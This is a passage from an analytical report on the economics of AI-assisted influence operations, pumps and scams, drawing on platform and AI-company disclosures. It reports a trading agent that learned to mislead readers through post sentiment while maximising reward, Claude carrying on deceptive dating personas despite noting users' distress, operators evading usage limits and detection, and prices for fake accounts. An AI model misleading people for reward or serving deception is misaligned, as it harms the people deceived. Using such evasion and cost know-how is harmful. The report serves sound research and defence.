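More activity did not always mean more discussion. At the end of the campaign against public institutions, 43% of the civilians' measured posts were about the topic. In the campaign for Russia and insect-eating, only 4% were about either subject. An organiser who compared the campaigns by discussion alone would see a roughly tenfold difference, but the shifts in opinion differed less than threefold.

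### A trader that learned to mislead

In these simulations, the researchers told the agents to promote something or to defraud people. The trading program in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) was given no such instruction. It learned by trial and error in a simulated stock market built from real Nasdaq orders, and its only reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. At each step it chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative to make a social media post about the stock. A small Llama model then wrote the post in that tone.

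One simulated trader posted about a stock, and another read the posts and traded on their mood. The first learned to increase its reward by changing the tone of its posts. Nobody had told it to mislead anyone, but it could make money by doing so.

Byrd's result depends on a trader he built to treat what it reads as true. In the market for a large company's shares, a few posts would have little effect amid the news and professional trading. Such a trader is more realistic for memecoins, where some bots buy when the number of replies rises. A trading agent with access to social media might then start manipulating prices without its owner planning it. With a single account, this would not be a coordinated campaign, but an owner who gave the agent a hundred accounts might end up running one.

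### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that these abilities will reinforce each other. If agents can coordinate without constant orders, pass as people, stay active for months and learn from their results, one organiser could make it look as though many independent people agree. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so the false agreement could shift views even if no single post is convincing. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

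The evidence that agents can coordinate without central command comes from simulations. Even in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the operators reached ordinary users most effectively when a separate agent drew up a common plan. On pump.fun, coordinated wallets often act for a single owner. Most organisers have little reason to give up central command, because software makes it cheap. They save money by replacing people such as the Social Design Agency's 24 monitors, whether or not the agents have a leader. A pump organiser also has to keep the coin's name secret until a particular second, and agents that make their own decisions could give it away. Schroeder and colleagues themselves warn that loosely governed agents might abandon the limits set for them.

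There is some evidence that AI agents can pass as people. In a small WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers mistook an AI agent for a person. But making one account convincing is easier than making a hundred look unrelated. In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the operators' posts scored about 0.9 for similarity to each other, while ordinary users' posts scored about 0.6. Schroeder and colleagues expect future agents to vary their language and timing more.

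**Staying active.** People have kept false accounts going for years, although the Internet Research Agency needed day and night shifts. Software needs no shifts, but the longest test with real people described so far lasted a week. Persistence could be valuable because the effect of a single conversation fades. In the contest between AI and skilled human persuaders, little of the AI's effect was left five to ten months later. But when a platform removes an account that has been used for a year to make friends, the organiser loses that year's work, so S is higher than for the disposable accounts the Social Design Agency planned to use.

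The best evidence from a real platform that people follow a faked crowd involves no AI agents. On pump.fun, more traders arrived after fake trades and comments began, though some would probably have come anyway. The effect on political opinion could be much weaker, because traders have a special reason to follow other buyers, whose purchases push up the price, and voters gain nothing comparable from agreeing with strangers.

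The weakest part of the argument may be the assumption that many people will see a false crowd. Schroeder and colleagues see the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 as an example of how cost and slow pace limit human operators. But its posts mostly reached a small group of committed partisans, and faster agents would still need a way into other people's feeds. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to map social networks and join the communities that matter most, which might widen their reach. They also expect some forces to limit manipulation. Users may move to private groups or rely more on verified news outlets, and platforms have a commercial reason to act if fake accounts drive people away.

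**Learning from results.** Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm with enough feedback could run millions of small experiments and spread the messages that work best. Their article gives no example of agents doing this on a real platform. Software can produce the variations almost instantly, but each one needs an audience. Suppose 2% of the people who see a post click on it, and a new wording would raise this to 2.2%. By a common rule of thumb, an organiser would have to show each of the two versions to about 80,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A million such experiments would take 160 billion views. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take only about 4,000 people per version, and dropping weak versions early would reduce the numbers further. A campaign with a small audience could therefore detect only large improvements.

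Feedback is also more useful in a pump than in an influence operation. A pump organiser can measure within minutes how much money a change brought in, much as Byrd's trading program could. The sponsor of an influence operation can count clicks and likes just as quickly, but these are a poor guide to votes. Agents that learned to maximise them might only get better at pleasing people who already agreed.

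## Campaigns already run with AI: output, staff and audience

Most of the evidence on whether campaigns find real readers, and on how many people an organiser still has to employ, comes from the companies that shut campaigns down. Neither can be measured with a simulated crowd. Three of these companies published detailed accounts between August and October 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its language model, Claude. Meta described networks it removed in the first half of 2026, and identified some use of generative AI in every one. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT.

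The table compares ten of these campaigns. Its categories come from the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). Meta gave follower counts instead of categories.

| Campaign | Reported by | Known staff | Accounts | Output | Audience | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency's news sites | Anthropic | Unknown | About 70 for the sites, over 250 for comments | At least 8,913 articles | Little engagement; category 2 | Wrote and rewrote articles |
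| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Unknown | About 1,000 | Fake news site, dossiers, artificial views | No breakout found; category 2 | Built the software, rewrote news |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | 1 person | Unknown | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | No wider audience found; category 3 | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts |
| Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic | 1 person | Unknown | Batches of 50 tweets | None outside the network; category 1 | Wrote and polished tweets |
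| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | 1 operator | About 300 | Reports, dossiers, UN testimony | Category 3 | Wrote to standing instructions |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 1 operator, plus station staff | – | Daily broadcasts | Radio listeners; category 4 | Wrote scripts and managed staff |
| Israeli for-hire network | Meta | Unknown | 1,259 | Mass comments | 248,000 Instagram followers | Wrote comments automatically |
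| Iranian network aimed at the US | Meta | Unknown | 35 | Memes and comments | 79,400 Instagram followers | Made some of the content |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | OpenAI | Operators and local researchers | – | Research, forged documents | Category 5 | Mainly wrote internal reports |
| Iranian fake journalists | OpenAI | Unknown | 7 invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles | Readers of real news outlets | Supported the personas, wrote comments |

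### One operator in place of a department

In Bangladesh, one person ran a fake-news operation in support of the Awami League, a party that has been out of power since an uprising in July 2024. The operator's program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude at a time. Anthropic's totals imply about 100 such batches. Another script queued the finished videos on YouTube. The operator meant them for rural party supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

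AI let this operator run a video operation without a team, but it probably saved little money. At Musser's average of 44 cents for a short post, writing the 1,500 headlines by hand would have cost $660, though the 300 stories would have added to that. The operator also rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around Anthropic's limits and avoid detection. If each account took the half hour to two hours that Musser allowed for recovering from a ban, that added up to between 15 and 58 hours.

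High output is not new either. The French agency, LKM Company, published its 8,913 articles on about 70 sites that posed as local newspapers. DC Weekly, the Russian-run site described earlier, published more than twice as many in eight months of 2023. LKM's software offered more variety, since it produced articles in about 20 languages and could slant the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. The sites took no consistent side, and Anthropic concluded that LKM wrote for whoever was paying.

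Several operators used AI as much to run their organisation as to address the public. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic supplied stories to Radio Lengo Songo, a station set up in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The operator had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also helped write the criteria for scoring employees' articles and recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss.

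The Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) also describes operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports and to write code that would log in to social media accounts automatically.

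Nobody has published how the Russian agencies divided their wage bills between persuasion (M) and organising (O). These newer cases suggest that some organisers think they can save a lot on O. They don't show how much, because an AI developer can see a request for a staff appraisal but not how long a manager used to spend on one. AI also makes reports easier to write, which has a drawback for the sponsor, because the Social Design Agency already sent its sponsor flattering accounts of its own success and a contractor with a chatbot can produce more of them.

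Some operators now store their methods in files that an AI agent reads before it starts work. The operator whom Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates officials reused one instruction file across hundreds of sessions in the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. People linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile, shared files that listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Anthropic notes that people who produce content with such files don't need to coordinate with or even know each other. To keep its posts consistent, the Internet Research Agency paid reviewers to read them and send criticism to the specialists who wrote them.

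### Where the audiences came from

Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The Kenyan operator's tweets, meant to look like comments from ordinary citizens, praised an energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. They never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers. The operator used the same method to advertise shops.

All the networks that Meta described used AI, but their followings ranged from a few hundred accounts to more than a quarter of a million, so using AI can't explain why some of them found an audience. A Ukrainian living in Bulgaria appears to have run one that resembled LKM's, with news sites full of AI-written articles under the names of invented journalists. Its 88 accounts had about 500 followers.

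Most campaigns that reached real people did so through an institution that already had an audience or through people on the ground. Radio Lengo Songo, for example, already had listeners. Anthropic banned four users who were preparing material for Russian state media such as Sputnik and RT, and at least some of that material aired.

Dark Clark ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America that publicly studied the region's Indian diaspora and its relations with India. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees did much of the centre's research, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI placed the operation in category 5, the first it had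 disrupted at that level. People therefore did much of the publicly visible work in the campaign with the highest rating in the table.

In the Iranian operation that OpenAI reported, the operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these drew little attention. An outlet that accepts an article already has readers, whereas an unknown account posting a comment has to find them.

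The MEK-linked operation reached its audience by impersonating a real activist. Its operators cloned his Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not know AI was involved. The operators also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. People answer a friend more readily than a stranger, so impersonating a friend makes it easier to get their attention. But this only reaches people who know that friend, so the operators need a new identity to copy for each circle.

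The Breakout Scale is only a rough guide to the size of these audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. LKM's much larger network is only in category 2. Posting the same video on more platforms can raise a campaign's category without bringing in many viewers.

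The number of accounts is also a poor guide to audience size. The Israeli network had 1,044 Instagram accounts, which averaged about 240 followers each, while the Iranian network aimed at the US had 31, which averaged about 2,600. Many of the Israeli accounts existed only to comment on the network's main accounts, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". Even if all the network's accounts followed the main ones, they would make up less than 1% of the 248,000 followers, though the operators could have bought other followers.

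The Malaysian platform could fake an audience on demand. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build it and sold access to clients. The platform used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard also attributed millions of views for another official to the network, but Anthropic couldn't verify this figure. A client who pays for views may be satisfied with such a figure even if no voter saw the post.

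### Did agents run every stage?

On 18 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had handed influence campaigns over to AI agents (*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). US officials said this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese open-weight models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages. Hundreds of agents had worked on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. People familiar with the campaigns called them crude.

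A month earlier, Meta had written that it had not yet seen such agents "deployed extensively at scale". Both statements can be true, since a few first attempts are not extensive use. Meta had also seen operators build AI into automated systems that needed little human work for each post. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the Iranian campaign, which both seem to describe.

The officials described fake accounts, active in the first half of 2026, that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. These accounts were very likely part of an Iranian network that Meta removed in the same period, which had about 79,400 followers. That network's accounts posed as people in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta and tagged journalists and politicians, and some were meme accounts with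 anti-Republican content. The newspaper article mentions that Meta's report identified Iranian campaigns that used AI, but doesn't match the campaign the officials described to a particular case in the report.

If they are the same, the operation was small on Meta's platforms, where the network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. In 2014, the Internet Research Agency expected each worker to maintain 16 accounts, so two or three people could have run all 35 by hand. Agents might have saved the organiser those wages, but a small office could have done the same work there. The hundreds of agents that officials described must have worked mostly on other platforms or in other campaigns.

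Meta's statement that only some of the network's content was AI-generated doesn't show how much of the work agents did, because an agent can post copied memes and a person can post AI-generated pictures. Meta can see the posts and the connections an operator uses, but not necessarily what is running on the operator's computer. Intelligence agencies may have seen more, but the officials spoke anonymously and gave no technical evidence. Their claim that agents ran the Iranian campaign is plausible but unconfirmed.

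In one of the Israeli campaigns, an official said, agents belonging to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, created thousands of accounts and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* reports that IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the project defensive research and denied that the firm runs influence campaigns. Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement.

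Sellek had reason to play down the effect. If IntelEye bought the accounts, it paid someone else for the first stage instead of using its agents, and it lost about 90% of the accounts it bought. Meta's Israeli network also had roughly 1,000 accounts, but it targeted other countries, so nothing shows that it belonged to IntelEye.

Much of the automation in Anthropic's cases is simpler than what the officials described. The Bangladeshi program requested the same kind of batch each time, and LKM's program requested articles in a fixed format. Neither program had to make decisions about the campaign, so both resemble the pump.fun scripts with a language model added. The MEK-linked operation came closer to using a true agent, because its software stored long-term notes and kept producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved material and human reviewers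 corrected it.

Some of the officials worried that similar campaigns would target American voters before the November midterm elections. They based this forecast on what the technology could do, not on a campaign they had observed.

### AI personas that make money

Fraud operations have gone further in replacing the people who talk to targets with AI. Anthropic found a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people chatted with more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per user.

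A worker who sent one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 6,720 in two weeks, so the dating studio would have needed about 350 people to write these messages by hand. The Myanmar scam division that Gressel and colleagues described had slightly fewer people, about 300. Gressel and colleagues had not heard of any scam group that had automated the whole trust-building stage, but the dating studio came close with a model that any customer could rent.

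The operation still needed some people. About a quarter of the profiles that users saw belonged to real workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to show that the app was genuine. A second AI model suggested three replies for the workers to choose from. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow.

The business also didn't have to persuade victims to hand over a large sum, a step that scam groups leave to senior staff. Users spent a quota on messages and matches, and bought refills with in-app coins. The organiser therefore earned money from the conversation itself and could profit from people who would never have sent savings to a stranger. Anthropic published no revenue figures, so the profit per user is unknown.

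A fake investment group more closely resembles the pump. A newcomer joins a chat where many apparent investors post their profits and thank the person giving the tips, but one organiser controls most of them. If AI played the other members, the organiser could give each target a separate group of fake investors at little cost. The dating studio's 4,700 personas would fill 94 groups of 50.

Neither Anthropic nor Meta describes a group of this kind among its fraud cases. Meta removed more than 2,000 accounts, mostly run from Ghana and Nigeria, that promoted fake investment platforms and a fake cryptocurrency to West Africans living abroad. The accounts led people to outside websites and private messages, where Meta couldn't see what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and other scams.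 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign.

These cases show that AI helps investment scammers talk to targets, but not that anyone has filled a group with AI members. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exist, because an organiser could host the chat on Telegram, where Meta has no access, and run the personas on an open-weight model, whose use Anthropic and OpenAI can't monitor.

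AI also helps fraudsters find targets. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that flooded Facebook groups with AI-generated pictures, celebrity bait, and religious or political posts. When people responded, the operators told them they had won a prize and asked for a fee to release it. Like the absurd emails that Herley studied, the posts separated receptive people from everyone else. They also contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns much as advertisers do.

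Meta nevertheless found that no one had automated fraud from start to finish. Scammers still had to set up businesses that could accept payments, move money without alarming the victim and launder the proceeds. Making conversations with victims cheaper doesn't remove those costs, and if it brings in more victims, scammers have more money to launder.

### Who gets caught, and who reports it

Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical misuse. An AI developer also sees only the people who use its own models, so a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers won't appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records. A platform may catch the campaign's accounts but be unable to tell which model wrote the posts.

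Early detection makes AI campaigns look less effective. Anthropic can see an operator planning a campaign and writing its material, and often bans the operator before the campaign has had time to find readers. It stopped LKM's network at that stage, so the network's low engagement is partly a result of the early ban and is weak evidence of how many readers the sites would have had after two years. Once a campaign is live, Anthropic has to rely on public posts and other companies' data to follow it.

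The estimates also leave out skilled operators who escape detection, which would make AI campaigns look weaker than they are, and clumsy ones that nobody wrote about, which would make them look stronger. Without a sample of campaigns that nobody stopped, there is no way to tell which gap is larger.

The companies also share leads, so their findings are not independent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, the invented think tank mentioned earlier. Meta found its part of that network after OpenAI shared information, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI. Adding up the companies' cases would count some operations twice, and sharing leads makes the companies more likely to find the same kinds of campaign.

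Each company has something to gain from its own report. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models they can monitor, so reporting misuse that they stopped helps justify that approach. Both also compete with the open-weight models that the US officials blamed. Meta owns the platforms where many of the campaigns took place, and benefits if readers believe its defences work and the audiences were small.

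Anthropic sampled the dating-app exchanges and reported that Claude stayed in character in nearly all of them. In a few, users revealed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued the conversation. These admissions are easier to trust because they embarrass the company. Anthropic explained that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments.

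## The inputs a campaign still has to buy: accounts, audiences and capital

A campaign in which AI writes every message still needs accounts to post from and people to read the posts. In a pump, someone also has to buy the coin before its price rises. In the organiser's accounting, A covers accounts and distribution, and K is the money at risk in the coin.

### The price of a phone number

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they accept a new user. SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards, receive these codes in bulk and sell them to people who open fake accounts. In October 2025, police carried out 26 searches, mostly in Latvia, against one such business. Investigators have traced more than 49 million accounts to it, according to CyberScoop.

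*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers found 17 sellers and took prices from four of the ten with the most web traffic. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, they weight each average price by the number of verifications in stock, so a large stock of cheap, unsold verifications can pull the average down.

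Between July 2024 and July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Prices also varied by platform, with global averages of $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

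A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, which come from business telephone services, but can't easily tell a physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If a buyer pays for every attempt, a 10-cent number that works 21% of the time costs about 48 cents per working account.

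The researchers also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operation aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. But a Facebook account opened in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing where it was opened. The pattern fits a rush of orders from influence operations, but it doesn't show who was buying, and scammers or advertisers may also want more local accounts at election time. The increase is small, since 15% of WhatsApp's average price is about 15 cents.

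### Fake engagement and how long it lasts

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, regularly buys fake likes, comments, shares and views for its own posts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest purchases, made from ten sellers between September and November 2025. The centre received about 99,000 interactions from 30,011 accounts. The report puts the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction, though it gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements.

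They also recorded the price of fake accounts and how many of the 30,011 accounts the platforms removed. In the table, the price per surviving account is the market price divided by the share of accounts still online.

| Platform | Price of an account | Accounts removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 1 cent | 84% |
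| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 7 cents | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 15 cents | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 8 cents | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 14 cents | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 26 cents | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | 96% | €18 | 70% |

An account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for the accounts that platforms remove. The prices per surviving account are rough, because platforms probably catch accounts that deliver likes in bulk sooner than accounts that an organiser uses sparingly. Prices are in euros, and the report gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.

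Deleting an account doesn't always remove its activity. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts, but most of their likes and comments stayed up. Losing the accounts after delivery may not matter much to a seller of fake likes.

### Why organisers pay for age

Platforms are most suspicious of new accounts. Facebook blocked the accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues opened by hand, and Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the ones the researchers opened with software. An account that has existed for a year has already passed the checks on new accounts, and its age makes it look more genuine to other users.

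The seller has to create accounts, wait, and absorb the loss of any that the platform removes while they age. If an account costs 9 cents to make and half are removed before they are old enough to sell, the seller has to earn 18 cents on each remaining account to break even. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) found that underground sellers mention an account's age in their listings (*Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*), but it is unclear how much extra buyers pay for it.

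In the first half of 2026, Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts that someone had created in bursts with a script, mostly in Pakistan, and then left largely unused. Meta believes the creators were storing them as "pre-aged inventory" for scams. It thinks one group probably made the accounts for others to use, though the same operators may have planned to both make and use them. At the price in the table, the same number of ordinary Facebook accounts would cost about €49,000.

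Dormant accounts are hard to detect because they produce almost no posts or connections for a platform to analyse. These accounts could be identified partly by their names, which the script had assembled in Hindi combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use. A language model would probably have produced better names. It could also give each account a plausible history of posts for very little money, although activity would give the platform more to examine. But no software can shorten the time an account takes to age.

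### Can agents open their own accounts?

One objection is that agents can now do all this unaided, which is how *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) describes the operations linked to Iran, China and Israel. Software simpler than an agent can also open accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a program that registered accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram. Another of their programs wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them on every platform tested, without human help after setup.

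This removes most of the labour, but the registration program still needed paid phone verification. Running many accounts without an obvious connection between them also takes separate devices and network addresses, and some platforms ban an address after a failed registration. Meta argues that such needs still prevent full automation.

Organisers can reduce these costs by sharing. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, model the saving when one phone number can verify several accounts:

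**cost of g accounts = v × ⌈g / s⌉ + e × g**

In this formula, v is the price of a number, s is how many accounts it can verify, e is the other cost of each account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a number costs 30 cents and verifies five accounts, and each account costs another 5 cents to set up. A hundred accounts then need 20 numbers and cost $6 + $5 = $11, compared with $35 if each had its own number. An agent that did the setup for free would save the $5, but the campaign would still have to spend $6 on numbers.

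Using older published prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate that estimates based on one phone number per account overstate the cost by 1.6 to 4.3 times. Sharing may also help explain why a finished Instagram account sells for about a cent when the average verification costs ten cents. But Meta's investigators use clusters of accounts that share devices to identify networks. In the prize scam described earlier, they found that a few devices were connected to a disproportionate number of the 500,000 accounts and pages. An organiser who uses fewer devices and numbers lowers A but probably raises p.

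The reply to the objection is therefore correct, but the sums are small for most campaigns. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called verification costs "absolutely trivial" in remarks reported by The Jerusalem Post. If each of the 80 people on the Internet Research Agency's US project had run 16 accounts, verifying all 1,280 at the average American price would have cost $333. Replacing every account weekly would have cost less than $1,500 a month, compared with the project's probable spending of about $160,000 a month.

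Account prices matter more if an organiser uses many personas for each target. Buying verifications for a fake Telegram investment group with 50 members would cost about $44.50. In the earlier example based on honeypot losses, each person approached was worth $5.55 on average. The organiser would have to use the same 50 accounts on at least nine targets to recover the cost of the verifications.

### Building, buying or borrowing an audience

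A new account has no followers, so few people are likely to see what it posts. Buying fake followers makes it look popular, but those followers don't read its posts or buy any coin it promotes. The organiser has to attract real people or pay for access to them.

Attracting an audience takes time, so established accounts have a selling point. One seller quoted by Beluri and colleagues warned that growing a new account "can take months". The researchers found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces in the first half of 2024. The median asking price was $14 on Facebook, $17 on X, $298 on Instagram, $755 on TikTok and $759 on YouTube. The YouTube channels that stated their audience size had a median of 25,700 subscribers.

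*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) followed 4,641 YouTube channels on Fameswap, one of the largest of these marketplaces. Sellers asked $160.4 million in total for 823 million subscribers, or about $195 per 1,000, compared with about $16.50 per 1,000 for fake subscribers in an earlier study. The asking prices are inflated, since the average listing was $5,400 and the average disclosed sale was $731, though small channels may be more common among disclosed sales. Even so, $731 would pay for about 1,660 short posts at Musser's average cost for human writers.

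Buyers seem to keep the audience. Of the 4,641 channels, 1,024 changed identity during the study, and on average they kept gaining subscribers. About 85% of channels were still online after 200 days, whether or not they had changed identity. Just over half of the changed channels later posted about subjects that YouTube regulates because of their potential for abuse, including politics, news and cryptocurrency. That content was not necessarily false, and subscribers who stay may ignore the new videos. When a Paraguayan account for vaccination information became a political account in 2022, its 22,000 followers did notice, and complaints led the owners to remove it within days.

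AI can help build audiences for sale. One channel in the study attracted 1.19 million subscribers with mostly AI-made videos of entertaining facts, and later became a political news channel. About 11% of the changed channels had AI-generated content, compared with 2% of ordinary ones. But the study doesn't report how many AI-made channels failed to find viewers, which a seller would need to know to work out the cost of a successful one.

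Advertising is faster. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements from purchased accounts and received 206,234 views and 200 likes. That is €0.65 per like and €0.63 per 1,000 views, about ten times the price of fake views on X. The posts were non-political tests that did not seriously try to persuade anyone, so a skilled campaign might do better. AI can produce and test more versions of an advertisement, but the platform still charges for showing them.

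A hired influencer brings an audience that already trusts them. The organiser pays for access to that audience, so cheaper scripts would save little. Each person hired could also reveal the arrangement. Prices for secret endorsements seldom become public, although US prosecutors have linked payments from a Russian disinformation campaign to American influencers.

Owning a broadcaster gives the organiser more control but requires the largest commitment. Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic used AI to write scripts but still needed employees and transmission equipment.

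The cheapest way to reach an audience is to comment under other people's popular posts. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, compared older and newer networks for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. It found that newer fake accounts interact less with each other and more with journalists and influencers, and that their comments fit the posts they answer. AI makes this much easier, because someone previously had to read each post and write a relevant reply. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing the incursion as fake. That figure doesn't measure how many people read or believed their comments.

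### The money behind a pump

Political campaigns put little or no capital at risk, but a pump's organiser has to own the coin before other people start buying. In the 355 pumps that Dhawan and Putniņš studied, organisers spent about $69,000 per pump before the announcement, if they did all the buying in that period. They get most of it back when they sell, but they need the full sum at the start. The creator of the VAULT honeypot token needed about $12,500 to take $1,589 from buyers.

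The market also has to be thin. On pump.fun, the price formula treats a new token as if its pool already held 30 SOL, so buying another 30 SOL's worth quadruples the price. If the pool held 3,000 SOL, the same purchase under the same kind of formula would raise the price by 2%. An AI agent could search thousands of coins for thin markets.

Above all, a pump needs buyers who bring their own money. In the earlier pump.fun example, the creator spent 5 SOL and other traders then spent 30. If those traders were fake accounts controlled by the creator, the creator would have to supply all 35 SOL. Selling everything would return that money, less about 0.7 SOL for the platform's 1% fee on each trade. A thousand AI personas would not change this result, because the creator would still be paying for every coin they bought.

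Fake buyers pay off only if they attract real buyers who together lose more to the creator than the 0.7 SOL spent. These real buyers can include trading bots that react to a token's apparent popularity.

Launch platforms have done more than AI to reduce the capital a pump needs. A creator can start a token with a few SOL because no one else owns any of it and a small purchase moves the price.

### Which costs are falling

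Content has become very cheap. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos for €10. Opening accounts also takes less labour than it used to wherever software can do it.

Account prices rose between 2024 and 2025 on every platform that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared. The lowest price of a phone verification rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for X and VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok. Platforms removed about 50% of the accounts that delivered fake engagement, up from 13% the year before, so buyers had to replace them more often.

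A standard package of fake likes, comments, views and followers became cheaper on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte but more expensive on X, YouTube and Instagram. No comparable price series exists for real audiences. Cuevas and colleagues found 25,404 listings on Fameswap across all platforms, about eight times as many as researchers found there between 2019 and 2021. Cuevas and colleagues link the market's growth partly to cheaper AI content. More supply should push prices down, unless demand has grown just as fast.

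Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher account prices partly as a sign of stronger platform defences. Cheap AI could also be contributing. If it lets one person run 500 accounts instead of 16, that person has a reason to buy more, and the extra demand would raise prices.

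## How campaigns are detected and what AI changes

The accounts, messages and purchases that a campaign needs all leave traces, and p, the chance that somebody stops it, depends on how well defenders can read them. AI agents change what a campaign writes much more than what it has to buy, so they hide some traces and barely touch others:

| Signal | What defenders look for | Effect of AI agents |
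|---|---|---|
| Text | Copied wording | Remove it |
| Text | The same claim in different words | Weaken it, mainly in quiet campaigns |
| Timing | Accounts that act at the same moment | Weaken it in influence operations, leave it in pumps |
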